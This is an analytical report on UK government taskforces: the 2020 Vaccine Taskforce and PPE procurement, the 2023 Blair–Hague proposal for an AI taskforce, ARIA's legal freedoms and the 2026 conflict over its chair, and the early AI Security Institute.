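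Each purchase also needed its own full business case, often more than 100 pages long, and a full accounting officer assessment. The taskforce saved time mostly by waiting less for approval. BEIS's investment committee took seven to nine days instead of its usual four weeks. A purchase above £70 million would normally have gone from the committee to the Treasury and then to the relevant ministers. For the taskforce's purchases above £150 million, a Ministerial Panel combined these two steps in one meeting. Its members were the business secretary, the health secretary, the Chief Secretary to the Treasury and a Cabinet Office minister. A panel of senior officials handled smaller purchases.

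The Ministerial Panel had met six times by 8 December and had approved every vaccine contract. The taskforce had already narrowed about 190 candidates to a shortlist of 23 and begun detailed checks on 12, so the panel's approval of every contract may not be a sign of rubber-stamping.

### The Pfizer contract, May to October

The vaccine from the American company Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech used messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for the body's cells to make part of the virus. No regulator had approved an mRNA vaccine before.

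Bingham first contacted BioNTech in May 2020, through an executive whose previous company she had backed. Dix's team then assessed, in three stages, whether the vaccine was likely to be safe, whether it would work well enough to win approval, especially in the people most at risk, and whether the companies could make it quickly in large quantities. Pfizer and BioNTech answered questions openly, and the team concluded that they could deliver.

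By July, the UK had agreed non-binding terms with Pfizer and BioNTech for 40 million doses, the most the companies would guarantee. Both companies then phoned to warn that the Trump administration planned to requisition the entire supply. To secure its doses, the UK would have to agree within 24 hours to protect the companies against legal claims. Officials had spent the previous weeks estimating what such claims might cost, and they met the deadline. The UK became the first country to sign terms with the two companies.

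The binding contract followed in October, about five months after the first contact. On 9 November, the companies announced that the vaccine was more than 90% effective. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, approved it on 2 December, and the NHS gave the first dose on 8 December.

Shortening the committee stage saved about three weeks, but the taskforce probably saved more time by changing the order of the steps. It reserved the doses in July and finished the paperwork while the companies tested the vaccine. An ordinary department would have struggled to do this under the Treasury's rules on naming a preferred supplier early.

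### What the taskforce bought

By 8 December 2020, the government had signed contracts for five vaccines, covering 267 million doses at an expected cost of £2.9 billion. Non-binding agreements for two more would bring the total to 357 million doses and £3.7 billion, or about £10 a dose.

| Vaccine | Type | Doses (millions) | Agreement in 2020 | Outcome in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford–AstraZeneca | Viral vector | 100 | Contract, August | First used 4 January 2021 |
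| Valneva | Whole virus | 60 | Contract, September | Order cancelled in 2021, vaccine approved later |
| Pfizer–BioNTech | mRNA | 40 | Contract, October | First used 8 December 2020 |
| Novavax | Protein | 60 | Contract, October | Approved February 2022 |
| Moderna | mRNA | 7 | Contract, November | First used April 2021 |
| GSK–Sanofi | Protein | 60 | Non-binding, July | Approved December 2022, after a redesign |
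| Janssen | Viral vector | 30 | Non-binding, August | Approved May 2021, not used |

The five contracts committed £914 million before the regulator had approved any vaccine. One contract provided a full refund if the vaccine failed, two allowed the government to recover part of its money, and two provided no refund. In four of the five, the government also accepted unlimited liability for certain legal claims. BEIS had expected to pay an average of £294 million per vaccine, but the signed contracts averaged about £580 million.

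According to the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce*, the UK was the first country to use the Pfizer and Oxford vaccines, and had used over 150 million doses of the Pfizer, Oxford and Moderna vaccines by the time the taskforce closed in September 2022. Hallett's *Module 4 Chair's Statement* calls developing and distributing vaccines one of the success stories of the pandemic. The National Audit Office's *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* (2022) cites an official estimate that vaccination had prevented up to 128,000 deaths by September 2021.

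The estimate covers the whole vaccination programme, which also depended on the scientists, the regulator and the NHS, so the taskforce cannot be credited with saving all of those lives. Oxford's researchers had started work in January 2020 and agreed a partnership with AstraZeneca in April, before Bingham became chair. The taskforce's contribution was to secure several vaccines early, and nobody has published an estimate of how many more people would have died if they had been secured later.

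The taskforce also made mistakes. Under the Oxford agreement, it hoped to have 30 million doses by September 2020, but in June the early production estimates proved far too optimistic. It expected GSK and Sanofi, two of the world's most experienced vaccine companies, to be its reliable fallback, but their vaccine was the last of the seven to win approval. Neither error did much damage, because the taskforce had bought other vaccines in case some failed.

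### Conflicts of interest, consultants and what came after

Bingham's appointment attracted accusations of cronyism. She had known Johnson since university, her husband was a Treasury minister, and the government chose her without an open competition. She says officials examined all her interests before she started, in a process she calls "thorough and impressive". She gave up two outside roles, and her firm agreed that its funds would not invest in Covid-19 vaccine companies while she was chair. The firm's listed investment trust also stopped trading vaccine shares until a year after she left.

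These precautions reduced the conflict but did not remove it. Pfizer, GSK and Janssen's parent company had all invested in a dementia fund that her firm managed, and the taskforce negotiated with all three. By December 2020, 38 taskforce members had registered at least one conflict of interest. This was perhaps unavoidable, since the people who knew the vaccine industry well had mostly worked in it. The main safeguard was that ministers made the final decisions, although they relied on the taskforce's specialists for the science.

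The taskforce also hired outside public relations consultants. Press reports in November 2020 put the cost at about £670,000. Bingham explains that the taskforce needed hundreds of thousands of volunteers for a national register for clinical trials, and that BEIS's press office did not have the skills to run such a campaign. She recommended the consultants after a colleague suggested them, but says that she had no previous relationship with them and that civil servants handled the contract. She does not address whether the price was reasonable. More than 500,000 people had joined the register by the middle of 2021, and nearly 50,000 volunteers took part in vaccine trials.

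The National Audit Office criticised the separation between the people buying vaccines and the people who would distribute them. Public Health England, which ran the existing vaccination programmes, complained that the taskforce's senior boards lacked practical experience of deployment. Neither it nor NHS England had regular senior representation on the programme board until September 2020. By August, three health bodies had each created their own deployment board, and the government had to merge the boards.

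Bingham's main complaint is about what happened after she left. Before going, she and Dix wrote recommendations for the future. In a copy from GO-Science's files, they propose a permanent National Vaccines Agency inside BEIS to coordinate manufacturing and maintain relations with the industry. According to Bingham, BEIS refused to publish the recommendations because they would look like government policy. She says officials then removed the industry experts and went back to treating companies as adversaries. The government cancelled Valneva's contract three weeks before trial results showed its vaccine worked. It also sold a national vaccine manufacturing centre, still under construction, to an American company, which later paused the work.

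Jones replies that the taskforce was always temporary and that its functions passed to permanent bodies, including the UK Health Security Agency. Carroll and colleagues agree that a taskforce should end, but think this one needed a clearer plan for closing from the start, particularly because temporary outsiders held so much of its knowledge. They also warn against "taskforcification", the habit of setting up a taskforce for every problem. Carroll now works for Moderna, which sold vaccines to the taskforce, although he states that he wrote the article independently.

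The government also had a good reason to buy a narrower range of vaccines in 2021. The extra vaccines were insurance against the failure of the leading ones, so they became less valuable once the leading ones worked. This could justify smaller orders, but it does not explain why the government let go of people and factories it might need in another pandemic. Bingham admits the taskforce fell short of its third goal, lasting resilience. She does not think another taskforce is the answer, because a competent government would keep the expertise permanently.

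Treatments for people who already had Covid-19, or who could not benefit from vaccines, went through other channels. A closing submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) described the therapeutics programme as "slower" and "more bureaucratic" than the vaccine programme. In June 2020, the taskforce provisionally agreed to buy a million doses of an AstraZeneca antibody treatment to protect 500,000 people with weak immune systems, but the health department later decided against it. Bingham blames this partly on a slower approval process, but cost is at least as likely an explanation. At her figure of £1,000 a dose, the order would have cost about £1 billion, more than a quarter of the price of all seven vaccines, to protect less than 1% of the population.

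### Protective equipment and the high priority lane

The UK entered the pandemic with too little personal protective equipment (PPE), and some of its stock had expired. The contracts meant to replenish the stockpile failed. Governments worldwide were competing for the same goods, and prices rose daily, if not hourly. *Module 5 Report* (Hallett, 2026) describes how ministers and officials had to improvise an entire system for buying PPE and delivering it to more than 58,000 places. Procurement law allows contracts to be awarded without competition in cases of extreme urgency, and officials used that exception widely.

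The government appealed to businesses and the public for help, and received far more offers than officials could sort. Ministers and others pressed officials to look at particular offers first, so officials created the high priority lane, known until April 2020 as the VIP lane, for offers that came through ministers, MPs, peers and senior officials. The National Audit Office reported in November 2020 that about one in ten suppliers in the lane had won a contract, compared with fewer than one in a hundred outside it.

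This gap does not prove favouritism, because offers in the lane might have been better on average. Hallett accepts that the source of an offer can matter, since an established manufacturer deserves more attention than a volunteer offering to knit masks, but a minister's acquaintance is not necessarily an established manufacturer. She concludes that the lane was a "misguided attempt to give priority to the most credible offers" and that it tended to favour suppliers with connections to the government. She finds no corruption by ministers or officials in the final decisions to award contracts. Courthouse News' *UK entered pandemic unprepared and wasted billions, Covid inquiry finds* quotes her as saying that the lane "should not have been set up and should not be repeated".

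The High Court had already ruled the lane unlawful in January 2022, after two campaign groups, the Good Law Project and EveryDoctor, challenged contracts with particular suppliers. It held that giving offers priority in this way breached the duty to treat bidders equally. But the judge also thought the two suppliers who had benefited from the lane would probably have won their contracts without it. Garden Court North Chambers, a barristers' chambers that took part in the Inquiry and strongly opposed the lane, notes in *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 5 report* that Hancock and Michael Gove, the Cabinet Office minister in 2020, continued to defend it in their evidence.

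The UK's four governments spent about £14.9 billion on PPE and wasted almost £10 billion of it. The health department had already written £8.7 billion off the value of its stock in its 2020–21 accounts. More than half of that was because market prices fell after the department bought the stock, and the rest was for defective, unsuitable or surplus equipment. The lane cannot have caused most of this loss, because any government buying at the peak of the market would have lost money when prices fell, and the ordinary route also produced surplus stock.

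Some suppliers may have been dishonest. MLex's *UK Covid inquiry presses need for accountability, transparency in procurement* (2026) reports that the Serious Fraud Office received 195 referrals of suspected fraud in pandemic equipment purchases, though a referral is only an allegation.

### What a process exemption explains

The exemptions help to explain why both operations were fast, since neither held an ordinary competition. Hallett credits the PPE buyers with obtaining equipment at the speed and scale the crisis demanded. But the exemptions do not explain why the taskforce chose well while the PPE buyers wasted so much. The taskforce's exemption was also fairly narrow, since every vaccine contract still needed a full business case and the approval of four ministers.

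The PPE buyers had a harder job in some ways. Hospitals needed masks within days, whereas no vaccine would be ready for months. The taskforce dealt with a limited number of identifiable developers, while the PPE teams faced thousands of unknown sellers. The taskforce could also make payments depend on the MHRA's approval, which gave it an independent check on quality. PPE buyers had to work with complicated product rules and no adequate guide to what they should buy. Better management would therefore not have removed all of the difference in results.

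But the taskforce could estimate how much vaccine it needed. Health officials told it to plan for 30 million people at risk, most of whom would need two doses, and Bingham set measurable targets for each of the taskforce's goals. The taskforce ordered 357 million doses, about six times the 60 million this group required, because it expected most of the vaccines to fail. The PPE teams also had reason to buy more than they expected to use, but they could not easily see what was in stock or how quickly hospitals were using it, so they could not reliably tell when to stop buying.

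The taskforce also had the expertise to refuse purchases. When Bingham arrived, officials expected to back vaccines from Oxford, Imperial College London and Moderna. Her specialists turned down Imperial's because they doubted it could be made at scale. They did so even though Johnson had told her he hoped the first successful vaccine would have "a British flag on it". They declined a contract with Moderna worth several hundred million dollars because they did not believe the company could deliver soon enough. Moderna's first doses reached the British public in April 2021, four months after Pfizer's. Hallett found that the government had too few officials with comparable experience of buying healthcare equipment in an emergency.

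Personal connections played a part in both operations. Bingham and her colleagues knew senior people at most of the companies they bought from, and she considered these relationships essential. These contacts helped the taskforce get answers quickly, but each vaccine then had to pass the same three-stage examination. In the high priority lane, a connection moved an offer up the queue before anyone had established whether the offer was any good. However, the National Audit Office found that the taskforce did not score the vaccines on a common scale, which made its choices harder to compare. Officials replied that ministers had to decide as information arrived, and that different types of vaccine could not be compared directly at the time.

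The taskforce left a business case and an accounting officer's assessment for each purchase, and BEIS kept a register of its members' conflicts of interest. The National Audit Office began examining this work in August 2020 and published its findings eight days after the first vaccination. Bingham thought the audit came at the worst possible time and told the auditors that it had obstructed her team, but it gave Parliament an independent account of the contracts while the government was still negotiating others. In November, the auditors' work on pandemic procurement had found that some PPE contracts lacked adequate records of why officials had chosen the supplier, so even officials who had chosen for good reasons had trouble proving it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Failures and systemic flaws left frontline workers without adequate PPE* accepts that putting speed before openness was understandable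 at the outset, but concludes that the continuing secrecy and the unfairness of the lane damaged public trust.

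## The Blair–Hague proposal for an AI taskforce under the prime minister, 2023

In April 2023, the British government announced a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce, inspired by the Vaccine Taskforce. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model that developers can adapt to many uses.) In *A New National Purpose*, published on 13 June, Blair and Hague (2023) set out the powers they thought the taskforce needed. Tony Blair had been Labour prime minister from 1997 to 2007, and William Hague had led the Conservatives against him at the 2001 election. They wanted the head of the taskforce to report directly to the prime minister, and the unit to be exempt from most of the process that an ordinary department follows.

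Blair and Hague wrote the paper's foreword. Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues (2023) wrote the rest for the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, Blair's think tank. One chapter covers how the state should organise itself for AI, though much of the paper is about other subjects, such as deepfakes and university courses.

### What the official advisers missed

Macon-Cooney and colleagues argue that the government's advisers on AI had failed at their main task. Nearly all large language models, which learn to produce text by predicting the next word, use a design called the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Macon-Cooney and colleagues say official advisory channels picked up neither the transformer nor its use in language models until ChatGPT was in the headlines at the end of 2022. If so, the advice was about five years late.

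Their explanation was that the government was asking the wrong experts. Neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, were out of favour until about a decade before the report, particularly in the UK, so many senior academics had built their careers on other methods. Later progress depended on huge amounts of computing power, which technology companies could afford and universities could not. Blair and Hague compared these academics to the biochemists of the 1940s, whose approach to understanding life gave way to molecular biology in the 1950s. They concluded that the government could not solve the problem just by consulting more professors from top universities.

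Macon-Cooney and colleagues mainly criticised the AI Council, a committee of outside experts that had advised the government since 2019. Its record is a little better than they suggest. In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, the Council sent the government a memo urging it to build national capability in foundation models quickly, according to the Council's paper *The UK foundation Models Opportunity* (2023). The government announced its taskforce four months later. The Council may still have missed the subject before ChatGPT, as its critics charged, but it was not to blame for the delay in those four months. In the same paper, the Council offered to help the government respond to sudden technical changes, which Macon-Cooney and colleagues thought it could not do.

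For the earlier years, Blair and Hague cite the most recent AI strategies of the government, the University of Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for AI), which contained little or nothing about language models. This is a serious omission, although officials can leave a subject out of a strategy even when an adviser has raised it. Blair and Hague also say that people in the industry had predicted some of the advances and privately warned of major risks. This supports their view that the companies knew more, but the government would still have needed a way to judge which warnings to believe.

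### A direct line and freedom from the Treasury

Macon-Cooney and colleagues thought that the state needed one unit with many talented people and the ability to act quickly. Most of their recommendations for the taskforce remove something that could slow it down:

- **A direct reporting line:** The chair should report to the prime minister, who would personally give the unit its authority.
- **Its own team:** The chair should be able to recruit staff instead of inheriting an existing group of officials.
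- **Legal freedoms:** The unit should be able to build infrastructure and other capabilities rapidly, with an Act of Parliament if necessary.
- **Independence from Treasury business cases:** A business case requires officials to state in advance what a project will deliver, and researchers cannot know in advance what they will discover.
- **More money:** The authors considered £100 million too little, since it was less than a tenth of the annual budget of Google DeepMind, the London-based AI company.

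Blair and Hague do not explain in detail how reporting to the prime minister would help, but Bingham's experience at the Vaccine Taskforce suggests that the main benefit would be influence over other officials. An AI unit would need that influence more than she did, because it would depend on many more departments. Blair and Hague also wanted a joint team from No 10 and DSIT, so that the prime minister would regularly have technical advisers in the room.

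Blair and Hague ask for "Vaccine Taskforce-level freedoms", but exempting the AI taskforce from business cases would go well beyond that precedent. The Vaccine Taskforce still had to write business cases but got quicker decisions on them. Its success is therefore good evidence for a quicker approval panel, but almost no evidence about what happens when a unit needs no Treasury approval.

The complaint about research is still reasonable. BEIS could roughly estimate a vaccine's chance of working and the value of the result, since everyone knew what a working vaccine would do. A team exploring how to control advanced AI could not estimate either. But the Treasury could approve a fixed sum for exploration and review the results afterwards, without granting a general exemption.

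### A research unit on a buying unit's model

Bingham's team had the simple task of obtaining vaccines as soon as possible. Macon-Cooney and colleagues acknowledged that nobody could yet define an equivalent task for AI, and they feared that a precise mission would lock in the assumptions of 2023. They therefore proposed an exploratory phase, in which the unit would look for where it could be useful. It would then submit a list of focus areas to the prime minister for approval and work on them much as the Vaccine Taskforce had worked on vaccines. It would set aside part of its budget to keep exploring.

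The case for exploring first is strong. The proposal listed recruitment programmes, research, laboratories, computer chips and AI tools for public services among the things the unit might spend money on, and choosing among them in June 2023 would have been guesswork.

However, the exploratory phase weakens the argument for an exemption. Ministers could approve the Vaccine Taskforce's purchases quickly partly because it had clear targets and a regulator to test every product. The AI unit would have neither while it explored, yet the proposal would let it invest freely then too. It would have the most freedom when good investments were hardest to tell from bad ones, much like officials buying protective equipment in 2020. In The Independent's *UK should set up ‘national lab’ to become world leader in AI*, Macon-Cooney insists on speed "but with clear goals", which the unit would lack during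 this phase.

The proposal's main safeguard is the prime minister's approval between the phases. But the prime minister would rely largely on the taskforce's own advice to judge whether it had chosen well. A limit on exploratory spending and a short review by outside scientists would make the approval more meaningful, though they would add a few weeks.

Blair and Hague also draw a doubtful lesson from the Vaccine Taskforce, which they say had little need to work across Whitehall because its mission was so specific. The National Audit Office criticised the taskforce's separation from the bodies that would distribute the vaccines. An AI unit with a direct reporting line and a process exemption could act alone, but it could not make other departments use its findings.

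### Company advice, scenario exercises and a published panel

Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted to dissolve the AI Council and give priority to "meaningful input from leading global tech companies". They also proposed a "tour-of-duty" programme, in which technical experts and executives from the companies would spend a year in the taskforce or elsewhere in government. In return, senior officials would spend a year in the companies' laboratories. They proposed a code of conduct to limit the risk that companies gained undue influence, but said it should not be onerous: "Months-long processes and extensive paperwork trails are the enemy."

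For the longer term, Blair and Hague wanted the government to prepare for several possible futures. They argued that, unlike with Covid-19 or climate change, nobody could make precise predictions about AI over the next few years. Departments should therefore rehearse their responses through wargaming, in which participants act out a crisis; scenario planning, in which they work through several plausible futures; and backcasting, in which they start from a future outcome and work out what would lead to it. Senior officials, political advisers and junior ministers would all take part. The Office for Artificial Intelligence, then the government's AI policy unit, would run the exercises with every department. It would use dedicated staff, because urgent business would otherwise crowd out the long-term work.

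Such exercises might have helped in 2020, when ministers often mistook scenarios for forecasts. A minister who had worked through three incompatible futures in an afternoon would be less likely to treat any of them as a prediction. The paper also proposed courses for leaders from politics, business, trade unions and charities, based on Finland's National Defence Courses, in which leaders from different fields spend about a month together practising how to handle crises.

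The most original recommendation is a panel of outside experts who would regularly answer questions about AI, with the results made public. The model is a panel of economists run by the University of Chicago's business school, which publishes each economist's answer and how confident they are in it. Such a panel would record the minority opinions and levels of confidence that SAGE's minutes mostly left out. It would also reduce any one company's influence, because its employees' answers would appear beside everyone else's. But members could not disclose their employers' secrets, so the panel would be least useful on questions where companies know much more than outsiders.

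### The cost of an inflexibility discount

Governments often save money by making longer commitments, such as signing a ten-year contract instead of a two-year one or buying equipment instead of renting it. Macon-Cooney and colleagues call these savings "inflexibility discounts" and consider them risky when AI is changing so quickly.

Suppose a department needs computing power for five years. A supplier offers a five-year contract at £10 million a year, or one-year contracts at £12 million a year. After two years, the department may find that it needs a different kind of machine, which it can rent for £12 million a year. If it has signed the long contract, it must pay for both.

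| | Needs stay the same | Needs change after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year contract | £50 million | £86 million |
| One-year contracts | £60 million | £60 million |

The long contract saves £10 million if needs stay the same and costs an extra £26 million if they change. It is the better choice only if the chance of a change is below 28% (10 divided by 36). An official comparing the two offers on price alone would choose the long contract however likely a change was.

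Falling prices strengthen the argument for one-year contracts. On the cautious assumption that the cost of a given amount of computing halves every two years, and that the one-year contracts follow that trend, five years would cost about £34 million in total. The long contract would then cost more even if the department's needs never changed. In practice, a supplier who expected prices to fall would offer a bigger discount on the long contract, and prices can also rise. The department needs to compare the discount with the value of being able to change its mind, as Collingridge's preference for correctable decisions also implies.

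Blair and Hague do not always follow their own advice. They call for investment over several decades, on the scale of the HS2 railway, and for the government to have an exascale supercomputer (one that performs a billion billion calculations a second) within a year. A long-term budget can leave room to change course, but owning a supercomputer would commit the government to one generation of chips for years.

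### ARIA, the legal model

Blair and Hague's largest proposal was a national laboratory with the placeholder name Sentinel. It would test advanced AI, develop ways to control it, and eventually become the "brain" of an international regulator. They wanted the laboratory to have the same freedom of action as the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds risky scientific research. They also wanted the taskforce to partly resemble the American defence research agency on which the government had based ARIA.

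ARIA chooses its own programmes. It appoints scientists and engineers as programme directors, gives each a budget and considerable autonomy, and expects many projects to fail. The Act that created it, passed in February 2022, allows it to give particular weight to the benefits of research that carries a high risk of failure. BEIS's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) describe its other freedoms and the surprising number of controls that remain.

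| Area | Freedom | Remaining control |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | Exempt from public procurement rules | Ministers can attach conditions to its grant |
| Staff | Appoints its own executives and employees | Ministers appoint the chair, must consent to pay, and can block executives on national security grounds |
| Results | May accept a high rate of failure | The head of the National Audit Office audits its accounts every year |
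| Partnerships | Can invest in companies, borrow money and form joint ventures | Ministers can stop an activity on national security grounds |
| Closure | Ministers cannot dissolve it for ten years | Its funding depends on government budgets |

ARIA's procurement exemption took effect on 25 January 2023, according to the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*. The Procurement Act 2023 kept the exemption by listing ARIA as an excluded authority, alongside the intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ.

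ARIA is also exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public the right to request documents from most public bodies. The campaign group Unlock Democracy objected in *Freedom of Information, but only if no questions are asked* that the American agency must comply with the equivalent US law, even though it works on national security. The objection is strong because ARIA's work is mostly less sensitive. ARIA must still keep public records and publish an annual report, and it answers requests for environmental information under separate rules.

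The ten-year protection only stops ministers from closing ARIA by regulation before February 2032. After that, they would need to consult it and win votes in Parliament. A government could still cut off its funding, and Parliament could repeal the Act, but so far neither has happened. The Johnson government committed £800 million to ARIA, and a Labour government later raised its annual budget. Plans published in October 2025 gave it £184 million for 2025–26, rising to £400 million in 2029–30 (DSIT, 2025). Researchers and companies have some reason to believe that the agency will outlast the minister who announced their project. Even this limited protection is the kind of inflexibility the institute warned about, though it may be worthwhile when the research takes years.

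ARIA has grown quickly, and its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) records 86 staff, 15 programmes and more than £500 million committed to research. Its chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, gives the example of a team that built a prototype battery for Arctic instruments in three months, when traditional funding might have meant waiting up to four years. The agency has also changed direction when AI moved faster than it expected, including in a programme on making AI safe. These are promising signs, but most of what ARIA can measure so far is activity. For example, it opened eight new programmes to applicants against a target of seven, but that does not show whether any of them will produce a breakthrough.

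An ARIA-style Act would also have been slow to take effect. The government announced its plan for a new research funder in December 2019. The bill spent almost a year in Parliament, and the procurement exemption took effect more than three years after the announcement. On the same timetable, the taskforce would have gained its freedoms in the summer of 2026.

ARIA and the Vaccine Taskforce also got their freedom differently. Bingham's authority depended on being close to a particular prime minister, while ARIA has legal protection because its founders wanted to keep ministers at a distance. Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted both for the AI taskforce, but a unit whose priorities need the prime minister's approval cannot also be as independent as ARIA. Closeness is probably more useful for a unit that advises ministers and needs other departments to cooperate, but it is easier to lose because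 it depends on one person's continuing interest.

### The dispute over ARIA's chair

In the summer of 2026, Matt Clifford, who had chaired ARIA since July 2022, accepted a job at the AI company Anthropic. He had co-founded Entrepreneur First, a firm that helps people start technology companies, and had been the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* describes the post as managing director of international affairs, responsible for dealing with governments outside North America. Clifford planned to remain ARIA's chair.

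McDonald (2026), the science minister, told Parliament in a letter that officials learned of the plan on 31 July. They judged that Clifford could do both jobs under certain conditions, which the department's interim permanent secretary agreed in August. Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and could not use information from ARIA to the company's advantage.

The appointment became public on 2 September. Two days later, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) that the two roles created "a clear conflict of interest". She pointed out that much of the research ARIA funds involves AI. She asked how the government would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, even unintentionally, and whether any conflict would be too serious to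 manage by having Clifford withdraw from certain decisions.

On 6 September, Clifford decided to resign. *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Frances Jones, 2026) reports that he said he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work. At the government's request, he agreed to stay until 6 November while it looked for a successor. Under stricter conditions for these two months, ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards.

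Onwurah's letter raised the problem of whether Clifford could do the job at all while avoiding the conflict, without accusing him of favouring Anthropic. ARIA was funding AI hardware, AI safety research and AI systems that carry out experiments, so a chair who withdrew from everything that might affect a leading AI company would miss a large part of its work. ARIA's *Conflicts of Interest Policy* (2024) notes that each conflict depends on its particular facts. McDonald's reply explained how officials had assessed this one but gave no general answer to Onwurah's question about when a conflict is too serious to manage, though he asked officials to consider stronger procedures.

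The critics also objected to the move itself. Darling (2026), in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, complains that British start-ups would now face competition from a well-connected lobbyist who was supposed to champion them. Clifford's resignation from ARIA did not resolve this, because he would still bring his knowledge of the British government and his contacts there to his new job.

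ARIA's exemptions make it harder for outsiders to check whether a conflict has affected a decision, because ARIA does not have to hold open competitions for its contracts and journalists cannot use freedom of information law to ask for its papers. The exemptions did not cause this conflict, which could have arisen at any public body. Officials had considered their safeguards adequate for about a month, but the arrangement ended less than a week after it became public.

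### Whether company advice leads to capture

Capture occurs when a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. It can happen without corruption, for example when officials hear mostly from companies, adopt their view of what is realistic, and think about where they might work next.

Macon-Cooney and colleagues were aware of the danger of relying on AI companies for advice. They warned that the companies could become more powerful than any private organisation in history, and they proposed a state laboratory partly to give the government expertise without conflicts of interest. In the meantime, they wanted the government to rely on the companies because they had the best knowledge. This order is defensible, since a government that refused the companies' advice would have been left with the advisers who, according to the paper, had missed the transformer. But it makes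 the company tours riskiest at the start, when the state is least able to check what it hears.

The Vaccine Taskforce also relied on people with links to industry, but a clinical trial would probably have exposed a company's false claim about its vaccine. There is no equivalent test for advice that a particular AI rule would be unworkable, or that a dangerous capability is years away. This makes the light code of conduct the weakest part of the proposal. The proposal is right that a vetting process lasting months would deter people on a one-year exchange. But it would take only days to bar them from working on matters that affect their employer and to publish a list of who has come from which company.

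People who lose out from a policy can also be left out of the discussion. In early 2025, the peer and film director Beeban Kidron attacked the government for relying on Clifford's advice while it considered letting AI companies train their models on films, songs and books. *Beeban Kidron Joins Calls Against Prime Minister's AI Advisor Over Tech-Firm Interests* quotes her as saying that "if you only listen to those who stand to benefit from a policy", you will hear that it is a great idea. The proposal for the AI Council's replacement has the same gap, because it gives priority to the companies and includes civil society only in the network around the Office for Artificial Intelligence.

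Having the taskforce report directly to the prime minister could make capture easier, because a company would need to influence only a few people. Companies also have reason to hire those people later. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister in 2023, became a senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025, and his former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, joined its external affairs team. The committee that vetted Sunak's appointment accepted that people could reasonably see it as giving the company unfair access and influence, although he had agreed not to advise on UK policy. Neither appointment is evidence that Anthropic influenced decisions in 2023.

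### The institute's own funding

Critics have similarly questioned whether the Tony Blair Institute can give impartial advice about technology. Its largest donor is Larry Ellison, co-founder of Oracle, an American company that sells databases and cloud computing to governments. In 2025, two of these critics, the investigative group Lighthouse Reports and the New Statesman magazine, calculated that he had given or promised the institute more than £250 million since 2021. The institute has replied that it is separate from Oracle and keeps its intellectual independence from donors.

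It also works directly with companies that have a stake in its advice. Its later report on using AI in the public sector, *Governing in the age of AI*, was a joint project with Faculty, an AI company that Marc Warner runs. Blair and Warner, who introduce the report, describe most investment in AI as "low-risk, high-reward", a claim that warrants some caution because Warner's company sells AI.

The 2023 proposals only partly support the suspicion. Cloud companies would benefit from a large increase in public spending on computing power and from more access to ministers. But the proposals also included making access to large amounts of computing power conditional on responsible use, requiring labels on deepfakes, and building a state laboratory as a counterweight to private companies. An industry lobbyist would probably have left these out. The funding is a good reason to check the evidence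 behind the proposals, particularly the recommendations to listen to companies, but it does not show that the criticism of the AI Council was wrong.

### What the government adopted

The government adopted the reporting line within five days of the institute publishing its proposals. On 18 June 2023, it named the technology investor Ian Hogarth as the taskforce's chair, reporting to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Five days is too short to find and appoint a chair, so the institute was probably supporting a decision that Sunak had largely made. The AI Council also closed in 2023. Later that year, the Government Office for Science published scenarios for AI in 2030, a much smaller effort than exercises with every department would have been.

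The taskforce had a direct line to the prime minister but remained inside DSIT, which still controlled its money. Bingham had a similar arrangement in 2020. The government did not give the taskforce an Act like ARIA's or a general exemption from Treasury business cases.

The spending recommendations fared worst. The institute wanted at least £2 billion a year for ARIA. DSIT planned £1.22 billion in total for the four years from 2026–27, about 15% of the institute's minimum over the same period. The closest equivalent to Sentinel is the AI Security Institute, to which DSIT allocated £60 million a year over those four years. Blair and Hague had used DeepMind's budget of about £1 billion a year as their benchmark for Sentinel, and argued that not funding such a laboratory at all would be better than making it too small to matter globally.

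## From the Frontier AI Taskforce to the AI Security Institute, 2023–2026

When Ian Hogarth took over the government's AI taskforce in June 2023, DSIT had about 1,500 civil servants and only one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD two months earlier to join. Hogarth set out to build a team that could test the most advanced models itself. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called this "a start-up inside government". By April 2026 its successor, AISI, was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from the public. In September Anthropic released a newer version without giving it to AISI first, and no British law required the company to provide early access.

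### Ordinary rules and a prime minister's backing

Hogarth had co-written an annual review of progress in AI since 2018. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* promised him an initial £100 million and "the same agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce. According to the progress report of September 2023, however, DSIT's permanent secretary was the accounting officer, and the taskforce's spending faced the same Treasury controls as the rest of the department's. The usual rules on conflicts of interest and on jobs taken after leaving government applied to all its appointees.

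The taskforce gained more from Rishi Sunak's personal interest than from any exemption. Sunak released Oliver Ilott, a senior official in his private office, to run the taskforce's civil service team. No 10's data science unit helped provide computing power so that researchers could start at once. Sunak had also persuaded the leading AI companies to promise early access to their models. A new team in DSIT would have struggled to get any of this through its own minister.

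Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools for making them safe. According to The New York Times, Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it looked as if its value might soon reach $900 billion, so the sale probably cost him a lot of money. Selling was a cleaner solution than withdrawing from decisions about Anthropic, since those decisions would be a large part of his job.

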